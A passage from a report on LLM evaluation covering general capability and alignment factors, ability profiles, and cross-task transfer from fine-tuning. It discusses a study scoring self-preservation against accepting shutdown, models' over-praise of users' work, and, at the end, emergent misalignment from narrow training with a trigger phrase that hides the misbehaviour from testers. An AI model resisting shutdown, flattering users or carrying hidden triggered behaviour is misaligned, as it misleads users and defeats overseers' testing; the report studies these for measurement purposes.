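Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores covered 19 kinds of problem, including logic puzzles, dates and sarcasm. For each kind, he fitted a curve that predicts the score from the number of weights, *n*:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*α*(ln *n* − *β*)])

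Here *c* is the score a model would get by guessing, *β* sets the size at which scores begin to rise, and *α* sets how steeply they rise. He subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and calculated the correlations between the residuals. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave a dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then put the scores on a version of the logit scale that allows for guessing and built a statistical model in which size directly influences the factors. In this analysis, the largest factor explained only 41% of the common variance, and the next two explained 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

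His results don't fully support this. He also analysed the logit scores without including size, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had already disappeared, so the cause must be the change of scale, which stretches differences between scores close to guessing or to 100%. Adding size improved statistics that balance fit against complexity, but it barely changed the factors' shares.

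His prediction test is also evidence that the scores share more than the effect of model size. He left out one kind of problem at a time, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error was 3.56 when he used only size and 1.47 when he used principal components of the other scores. His own factors had an error of 1.16, but their advantage over the principal components was not statistically reliable.

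The number of weights is only a rough measure of scale, however. Two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and more or better data could also raise many scores together. The remaining correlation of 0.48 therefore does not prove a general ability.

### Removing the effect of release date

Developers of the most advanced models often keep the number of weights secret, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line of scores against date, then repeated the factor analysis on each score's distance from the line.

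The table compares the results with those for size. Its rows use different measures, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable.

| Analysis | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Size | First component's share of total variance | 39% | 27% |
| Kearns | Size | Mean correlation between kinds of problem | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

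All three measures fell, but none came close to zero. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the drop was 24.1 points. The percentages also depend on extracting three factors, because a single factor would have 100% of the common variance by definition. Parallel analysis supported only one factor.

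Release date, like size, is a proxy for several things, including better data and training methods, so adjusting for it removes real progress as well as any coincidence of timing. A buyer choosing among models released within a few months of each other doesn't need the part of the ranking that only separates old models from new ones.

Zhu also checked whether four benchmarks of paid or agentic work measure something different from academic tests. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. In a prediction test, however, three factors accounted for 81% of the variance in a held-out work benchmark, compared with 77% for the average of the other 11 benchmarks. This small gain was statistically reliable with linear prediction methods, but it reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall.

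The academic benchmarks showed a similar gain, so this is not evidence of a special ability for paid work, but it does mean that one overall score leaves out some useful information, even when parallel analysis supports a single factor. A second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass that test, and with only 96 configurations, a smaller but real factor could easily fall short.

### A general factor for alignment

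The same methods apply to propensities. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure, protection of privacy and acceptance of correction. In one scenario, a user cites experience with a startup accelerator to get the model to drop a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 (clear failure) to 5 (exemplary behaviour). On 50 scenarios that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84.

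About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. Only the first passed parallel analysis, and Petrova and Burden describe it as a general alignment factor.

Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.11. They suggest that it may conflict with other aspects of alignment, since an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but also has to accept being shut down. The loading is too small to support this, because it means that the component accounts for only about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores, and with 24 models chance could easily produce it. The negative sign also fits poorly with their claim that models high on the factor show less self-preserving behaviour. Since a score of 5 stands for aligned behaviour, a negative loading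 would mean that generally better-behaved models do slightly worse on self-preservation. It is safest to conclude that the general score gives almost no information about this behaviour.

The alignment factor may partly reflect capability. Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch's capability scale, the factor's correlation with capability was 0.72, which corresponds to 52% shared variance. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the shared variance could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. The remaining variance includes measurement error, so it can't all be attributed to alignment.

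Another possible cause, which Petrova and Burden raise, is that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on privacy and resistance to manipulation. Differences in the amount of safety training would then make the scores correlate, as differences in size do in the Welsh and chess example. The ranking is compatible with this, since the five best models all came from Anthropic or OpenAI and the three worst from Mistral. The 24 models came from only nine developers, so they are not 24 independent cases.

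The test's design may also have strengthened the factor. One judge model scored every behaviour on the same scale, so if it was generally lenient towards certain styles of answer, many scores would rise together. The 33 alignment evaluations mentioned earlier were much more weakly related. This difference has several possible explanations, since the two sets covered different tests and models, but it is a reason not to assume that every collection of alignment tests will produce a strong general factor.

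Petrova and Burden suggest that a general score might predict behaviours nobody has tested, and that training one behaviour might improve others. The first idea is reasonable for new models from similar developers, though it needs testing on behaviours and models left out of the analysis. The second doesn't follow from the correlations. If separate training for each behaviour produced these correlations, training a model only on honesty could leave its protection of privacy unchanged.

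### Why the factor may not describe any single model

Psychologists have long disputed whether differences between people reveal how one person works. In 2004 Peter Molenaar used ergodicity to argue that they usually don't. A process is ergodic if the pattern across many individuals at one time matches the pattern within one individual over time. This requires every individual to follow the same statistical process, and that process to stay stable. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, Molenaar considered this extremely unlikely in psychology and called for more study of individuals. Molenaar and Campbell likewise conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that results about differences between people rarely apply to an individual.

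The two patterns can even have opposite directions. Suppose a tester records the average length and accuracy of three models' answers to easy, medium and hard questions. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, 60% right | 150 words, 50% right | 200 words, 40% right |
| B | 200 words, 75% right | 250 words, 65% right | 300 words, 55% right |
| C | 300 words, 90% right | 350 words, 80% right | 400 words, 70% right |

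Models that write longer answers on average are also more accurate. The averages rise from 150 words and 50% accuracy for model A to 350 words and 80% for model C. But within each model, longer answers are less accurate, because the model writes more when a question is hard. Model A's longest answers are therefore its least accurate, although the three models' averages might suggest the opposite.

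In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden similarly argue that even if a hidden variable causes differences between people, this doesn't show that it causes anything within one person. To support a claim about what happens within one person, a researcher has to describe the process inside the individual and include it in the analysis. In the Welsh and chess example, size explains why some models beat others at both skills. But each model has one fixed size and two separate mechanisms, so damage to its chess mechanism would leave its Welsh intact.

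The 75% in the analysis of 156 models describes differences between those models, not the share of one model's performance that comes from a general ability. A single model has only one level of the general factor, so that level can't explain why the model does better on some tasks than on others.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that tasks share no mechanism because no factor appears. Several tasks may depend on one mechanism in every model, but it won't produce a factor if it works equally well in all of them. For example, every written test requires the model to read the question, but if all the models read equally well, reading adds nothing to the differences between their scores.

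Results at the two levels can still inform each other if a theory makes predictions about both. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating psychological theories formally so that researchers can work out what each implies for differences between people and for processes within one person. Someone who believes that coding and mathematics depend on one reasoning process could predict that the two scores will correlate even among models of similar size and age, and that harder reasoning will lower one model's success in both subjects. Rating the demands of individual items is one way to test the second prediction.

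### What a general score can tell a buyer

A general score is still useful for choosing between models. Suppose a task has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, and a model is one standard deviation above average on that factor. Its expected score on the task is then 0.8 standard deviations above average. Individual models' scores vary around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, so 95% of such models would score between about 0.4 standard deviations below average and 2.0 above. About one in eleven would score below average on the task. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the task's loading is already known, which it rarely is in new work.

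Epoch AI notes that specialised models can get a low score on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. A company looking for a translation model could therefore reject the best one if it relied on a general ranking.

The writing platform could use a general score to narrow forty models to five, preferably comparing models released within a few months of each other. It should then test those five on its customers' work, because the score can't show which kinds of writing each model handles badly.

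## Build an ability profile of one model and predict new tasks

An average score doesn't show how hard the items were. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the high jump. An athlete who clears 85% of attempts may have faced a low bar, but if we know their limit is two metres, we can predict that they will almost certainly fail at three. A tester can find a language model's limits by rating how much of each ability an item demands and finding the level at which the model begins to fail. The tester needs results from only that model, and can then predict how it will do on any new item that someone can rate.

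### Rate what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating test items. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, finding details in a text and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the item is, since a model may have memorised a familiar question, and how long a competent person would take. These two features make an item harder or easier without changing the ability it needs. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single item need no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they leave more room for slips.

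Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the item doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above, with three example items per level. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for an item with four options.

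GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on a joint level for each item. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks test much more than their creators intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of nearly every other ability.

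### Find the level at which the model fails

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so the model should solve most items at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5.

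Llama's average on these items was 62%. If the tester repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues built profiles of 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason before answering did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested understanding of other minds. Some ability scores were above 5, where there is little data. The fitting method also assumes that every model fails completely at level 20 and gives this artificial point half of the total weight, so the highest scores depend a good deal on that assumption.

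Models have improved so much since o1 that profiling a current model requires harder items. Zhou and colleagues suggest re-rating items already at level 5 or above on a second scale, from 5 to 10, which would leave the older ratings unchanged.

### Predict single items on new tasks

The researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on an item, given the item's 19 numbers. They compared it with two programs that work from the text of the question. One uses the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

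The table gives each program's AUC, which measures how well it ranks successes above failures (guessing scores 0.5). Each figure is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
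| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though they needed seconds of training per model instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. They did better on unseen benchmarks, where their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other programs. The other programs probably did worse because wording typical of hard questions in one benchmark can be typical of easy ones in another. For GPT-4o on these benchmarks, the embeddings scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

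Even so, 0.75 is too low to rely on for single answers when mistakes have serious consequences. The drop also varied between models. GPT-4o went from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks, but o1 went from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard items and of benchmarks with overlapping demands, and they expect more varied data to help. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version published in *Nature* in 2026, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 version is GPT-4o's 0.88, which measures ranking rather than accuracy and comes from familiar tasks, so the 88% shouldn't be read as the share of correct predictions on an unfamiliar benchmark.

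Other researchers have used the scales to test models on fewer items. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) rated items on 16 of the scales, grouped items with similar demands and tested models on a few from each group. With 0.25% of the items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated models' full scores to within 3.2 points on average. This is easier than predicting scores on an unseen benchmark, because the tester has already run the model on part of the test.

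A model can also forecast its own results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 Python problems before attempting them, and most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

Some differences between tasks may be hard to predict from any broad ability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject didn't explain the variation. A model may therefore predict several columns of a table well but fail on another that seems to need the same knowledge.

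### Success as ability minus demand

Prunty and colleagues use an explicit formula instead of a trained program. For each ability that an item needs, they calculate a margin

*m* = *c* − *λD*

where *c* is the model's ability, *D* is the level the item demands and *λ* is the size of one step on the scale. If the item needs *K* abilities, the margins combine into

*z* = *α* − ln[(1/*K*) · Σ e^(−*m*)]

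*P*(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

*α* is a baseline applied to every item. Without it, *z* lies between the average margin and the smallest one, so a weakness in one ability lowers the prediction more than an equal strength in another raises it.

Suppose the writing platform has measured its model at 4.0 for logical reasoning and 2.5 for knowledge of history, with *λ* = 1 and *α* = 0. It is considering two new tasks, and runs 100 items of each after making its predictions. The numbers are invented:

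| New task | Reasoning demanded | History demanded | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a contradiction in a story's timeline | 2 | 1 | 85% | 53% |
| Find a historical error in a novel | 1 | 4 | 31% | 33% |

For the historical errors, the margins are 4 − 1 = 3 and 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The formula gives *z* = −0.82, or 31%. A plain average of the margins would give 0.75, or 68%, because spare reasoning ability would make up for the missing historical knowledge. The observed 33% fits the formula much better than the plain average.

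For the timelines, the margins are 2 and 1.5, and both rules predict about 85%. With 100 items, sampling error is only about 4 points, which is too small to explain the 53%. When the platform sorts the stories by length, it finds that the model solved 42 of the 50 short ones but only 11 of the 50 long ones. Reasoning and history ratings were the same for both groups, so the profile probably lacks an ability that matters in long texts, such as finding scattered details. To check, the platform can give the model only the relevant passages from the long stories. If its success rises to about 85%, the model can spot the contradictions once it has the passages. If not, the contradictions in the long stories may be subtler than their ratings imply.

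Suppose the check supports the first explanation, and a rater puts the long stories at level 4 for finding details and the short ones at 0. A success rate of 22% then implies an ability of about 1.7, from which the formula predicts a 63% success rate on stories at level 2. The platform can test this prediction on new level 2 stories. It shouldn't count the better fit to the original stories as confirmation, because it used those stories to add the third ability.

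### What the results of one model leave open

The platform had to choose values for *λ* and *α* because one model's results can't determine them. Three pairs of quantities are impossible to separate:

- Overall ability and baseline. If both abilities rise by 1 and *α* falls from 0 to −1, the predictions are still 85% and 31%.
- The weight of an ability and the model's level on it. Strong results could mean that the model has a lot of the ability or that the ability counts for more in the items. Prunty and colleagues therefore give every ability a weight of 1.
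- The steepness of the curve and the units of the scale. A weight of 2 and an ability of 4 give 2 × (4 − *D*). A weight of 1, an ability of 8 and steps of size 2 give 8 − 2*D*, which is the same.

Prunty and colleagues used a simulation with 20 invented agents to test how the choice of baseline affects ability estimates. Estimates of an agent's relative strengths and weaknesses correlated with the true values at 0.92. When each agent had its own baseline, estimates of overall level correlated with the true values at only 0.12. A baseline shared by all the agents raised this to 0.98. One model's results can therefore show its relative strengths and weaknesses, but its estimated overall level depends on a convention or on comparison with other models. Because the simulation generated its data with the same formula it used for the estimates, it doesn't show that real tasks combine abilities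 as the formula assumes.

The researchers then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 items rated for eight broad abilities. All six profiles had a similar shape, with high values for factual memory, language and social understanding and low values for planning actions and keeping track of objects. The gaps are less certain than they look because the average ability for factual memory, 5.6, is an extrapolation from items that never demanded level 5.

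Prunty and colleagues applied the profiles to work by asking 410 employees to divide 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities. They used these points as weights when averaging a model's abilities. The weighted average can be used to compare models, but it isn't a probability of success, because the points measure how important an ability is rather than how much of it the work demands. For example, language may be essential to a receptionist's work without the work requiring an unusual command of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and the order of the other five models changed little, so the profiles added little to a general ranking for choosing among these six models.

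### How people predict a model's success

Most users have no demand ratings and judge a model by the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this way of judging the human generalisation function. It gives how likely a person thinks a model is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x*′.

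The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, people usually kept their original estimates, so the researchers trained a program to look for pairs that would lead people to revise them.

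These judgements matter because people decide which questions to give a model. Suppose there are ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Its users notice this and give it only the arithmetic questions, so it gets 10 out of 10. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its users assume it can do all three and give it all 30 questions, and it gets 20 right. Model B can answer everything model A can and more, but its users see more errors.

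Vafa and colleagues found that, among the models of the time, larger ones did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes were serious, GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models, because a short exchange made people overconfident about it. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were much better at predicting other people's answers than a model's. They also changed their minds more after a model's wrong answers than after its right ones.

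These results are dated, because models now have fewer gaps of the kind that misled people about GPT-4, and users have had years of practice, which Rambachan expected might improve their judgement. Newer work suggests that expectations still matter. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how well they could produce an image with a chatbot, before and after they tried, and reports that their evaluations reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against a similar mistake, citing the models that could define a concept but often misapplied it.

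### Ratings by a model on scales made for people

Demand ratings can look circular, because one language model rates how hard the items are for another. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that other studies have found that such ratings agree well with people's. The ratings also helped predict results on unseen benchmarks, which meaningless ratings wouldn't do. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models in the 2025 study, and its results were the easiest to predict. But they were also the easiest to predict for the two programs that didn't use its ratings, so rating its own test items is unlikely to be the main reason.

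The choice of rater still matters. When GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the same items for the workplace profiles, they hardly agreed on two of the 18 abilities, so the researchers dropped those two. On the other 16, the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. A tester should therefore use at least two raters and check whether a prediction changes with the rater.

A deeper problem is that the scales come from human psychology. People may need planning to write a program, while a model may rely on patterns from its training data, so a task's planning rating could be wrong for the model. The ADeLe Team, which developed the general scales, replies that the initial list of abilities matters little as long as researchers test which ones predict a model's results. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as the full set. This supports using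 the scales for prediction but makes it harder to claim that each one corresponds to a separate ability inside the model.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes linking the levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed on an item. This would give each level a clearer meaning, but the levels would still measure how hard an item is for people. Prunty and colleagues accept that only results from real use can show where human-based ratings fail for models.

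### Ability profiles and propensities

A profile of abilities gives little indication of a model's propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend the method to cover these by rating the range within which a model can succeed:

*P*(success) = *A* · *σ*[*a*(*θ* − *l*)] · *σ*[*a*(*u* − *θ*)]

The model's propensity is *θ*, the limits of the range are *l* and *u*, and *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls outside them. The function *σ* is the same S-shaped curve as before, and *A* makes the highest probability equal to 1. Suppose a model must pick the pot with more money but prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

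On six existing benchmarks, the researchers added ratings for risk aversion, extraversion and answering beyond one's knowledge to the 18 demand ratings. For predictions on a benchmark left out of the training data, the added ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks in the training data, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance. The measured propensities followed the system prompt closely in most cases.

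Even with this addition, the method predicts whether a model gets an answer right, not how often it flatters. The writing platform can use demand ratings to interpret excessive praise, though. If the model praises an essay whose flaws are well within its measured ability to detect, lack of skill probably doesn't explain the praise. If the flaws are subtle, the model may have missed them. To find out how often the model over-praises a new kind of work, the platform still has to collect responses and count the ones with excessive praise.

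## Train on one task and measure the change in others

Once the writing platform knows how often its model over-praises, it may want to fine-tune the model to do so less often. It can't write examples for every kind of work that customers submit, but it could train the model on frank assessments of short stories and hope that assessments of business plans and code become franker too. To find out whether this happens, it has to measure transfer, which here means a trained change that also appears on tasks outside the training data.

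### The transfer matrix and its controls

A transfer matrix has a row for each kind of training and a column for each task that the tester measures. Where the two match, the cell shows whether the training worked at all. The other cells show transfer. Here are some invented rates of over-praise:

| Training data | Short stories | Business plans | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37% | 16% |
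| Recipes | 42% | 35% | 16% |
| Old assessments in the new layout | 38% | 30% | 14% |
| Frank assessments of stories | 12% | 22% | 13% |
| Frank assessments of business plans | 36% | 9% | 12% |

After training on frank assessments of stories, the model over-praises 22% of business plans, down from 37%. The controls show that frankness accounts for only part of this 15-point drop. Training on recipes, which have nothing to do with praise, lowers the rate by two points, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's behaviour. The control in the third row trains the model on its own earlier assessments, with all their praise, rearranged into the layout of the frank ones, which has a heading for weaknesses. That layout alone lowers the rate to 30%, so the frank content accounts for about eight points.

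Transfer can also differ by direction. Training on business plans lowers the rate for stories to 36%, only two points below the layout control.

The unrelated examples should come from the same writer as the others, because a model can pick up the traits of whoever wrote its training data. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers from three other models, which had not been asked to show any particular trait. After training on Qwen3-8B's answers, Llama's traits shifted towards Qwen's, and the shifts correlated at 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For a Nemotron model from Nvidia, it was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

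### Does mathematics training help with anything else?

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a Transferability Index to measure how far the gains carry over. For each group of benchmarks *g*, they calculate the average relative gain

Δ*R*(*g*) = mean of (trained score − base score) / base score

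and divide it by the gain in mathematics:

TI(*g*) = 100 × Δ*R*(*g*) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

An index of 100% means that the other group gained as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means that its scores fell.

Among more than 20 published models, those trained by reinforcement learning had higher indices than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Here, a larger model generated two sets of solutions, only one of which contained long reasoning.

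For reinforcement learning, they used a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets a reward *R* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already answer correctly at least occasionally.

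The table gives average scores and the indices that follow from the published benchmark results.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | | |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 86% | −41% |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 742% | −250% |
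| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 84% | 29% |

The two methods differ most on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. On other reasoning tasks, the indices are no higher for reinforcement learning, although Huan and colleagues report somewhat different values (80% for reinforcement learning and 69% for supervised training with long reasoning). The 742% is misleading because that model hardly improved at mathematics, and dividing by a small gain inflates the result.

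A low starting score has a similar effect. Most of the relative gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored 65% to 69%. Most of the 29% also comes from one conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the index for reinforcement learning drops to about 5%, while the index for supervised training with long reasoning stays near −37%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of damage from supervised training than of broad improvement from reinforcement learning.

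Even the damage may partly reflect a change in answer format. Both supervised models scored about 3% or less on a test of recognising hallucinations, compared with 36% for the base model. Scores could have dropped this far because the scoring program no longer found answers in the form it expected. Judging the same outputs by meaning would show how much ability the models had lost.

Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how far each method moves the network from its original state. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than supervised training did. Their measure of change in internal activity fits this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks it was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after supervised training with long reasoning, although the reinforcement-learning model improved on those tasks and the supervised model got much worse.

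### Mathematics gains from almost any training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time. The logic problems involve characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 other types. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
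|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores improved by 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on, but logic and puzzle scores improved greatly only with their own data. Small differences within the mathematics column mean little, because the same model's starting score ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%.

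Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found much the same pattern with six subjects and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Training on other subjects improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science. Improvement in logic, questions about tables and predicting a program's output mostly required training on the same subject.

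Both teams suggest that pre-training is the cause. If a model was pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, practice in working through almost any kind of problem may help it use that material. Pre-training data contains far fewer logic grids, so the model has less relevant material to use on them. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly by varying the amount of mathematics in pre-training.

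The science column also shows why a format check is necessary. The test, GPQA, offers four options, so guessing gives 25%. The untrained model scored 8% to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Training on mathematics or logic raised the score to about 20%, still below guessing, and those gains could come entirely from learning to finish with a readable answer. Training on science raised the score to 37%, which is harder to explain by readable answers alone.

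A matrix also applies only to the model's state when training begins. When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics and then science, the model scored 83% and 41% on the two tests. In the opposite order, it scored 78% and 25%. A prediction made by combining two rows of the matrix would miss this difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have reported both wider and narrower transfer. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on program-generated problems. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy by 29 points in algebra and 22 in geometry. Training on games also raised algebra accuracy by 22 points, though scores on abstract visual patterns fell slightly. By contrast, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found hardly any transfer from mathematics to code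 or science in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models got worse on logic grids.

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the instruct model, which had also learned to follow requests. These are their scores on Zebra, a set of logic grids:

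| Trained on | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 21.5% | 29.7% |
| Code | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| Liars and truth-tellers | 30.7% | 17.9% |

Training on code greatly improved the base model's score on logical reasoning, but it added less than a point to the instruct model's. Without this training, the instruct model already scored as high as the base model did after it. The base model's gain most likely came from learning to follow the instructions and present its answer properly. In the last row, one version gained 30 points and the other lost nearly 14.

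The prompt template can have an even larger effect. Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers using one template, then tested it on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. The model scored 73.2% with the training template and 1.8% with another. A tester who used only the second template would have concluded that logic training destroys mathematical ability.

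The results also depend on the model family. After the same kind of mathematics training, Stojanovski and colleagues measured a gain of 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and only 1.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. Cheng and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which Qwen models became better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other families showed a much weaker effect. Most of the transfer experiments use Qwen models, so the finding that almost any training improves mathematics may be partly specific to Qwen. Training with random rewards would be a useful control, since it exposes the model to the same problems without any information about which answers are right.

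Finally, Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects improved scores on easier tests, in basic programming and school-level mathematics, much more than on competition problems. Harder training data can also reduce transfer. When they trained on only the harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on HumanEval, a basic programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

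Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid mistaking format learning for transfer. They continued each run until accuracy stopped rising, to give every model time to learn the answer format. They also checked the pattern in the 32-billion-weight model, which followed instructions better from the start. These steps make comparisons between two trained models fairer, but the comparison with the untrained model still includes the effect of learning the format. To separate out that effect, they would need a model trained on the format alone.

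Despite these problems, it is fairly clear that a developer who wants a model to solve logic grids should train it on logic grids. Adding other subjects is often harmless. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on each separately. But Li and colleagues found that training on a mixture of mathematics and puzzles reduced the base model's average score on code from 67% to 45%, so it is worth testing the model on tasks that the mixture leaves out.

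### Narrow training with broad side effects

Propensities can change together too, sometimes in ways nobody intended. The best-known case is the training on insecure code mentioned earlier. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered that such narrow training can cause bad behaviour in many unrelated situations, and called the effect emergent misalignment. When the training examples contained flaws only after a certain trigger phrase, the broader misbehaviour appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who never used the phrase would have missed it.

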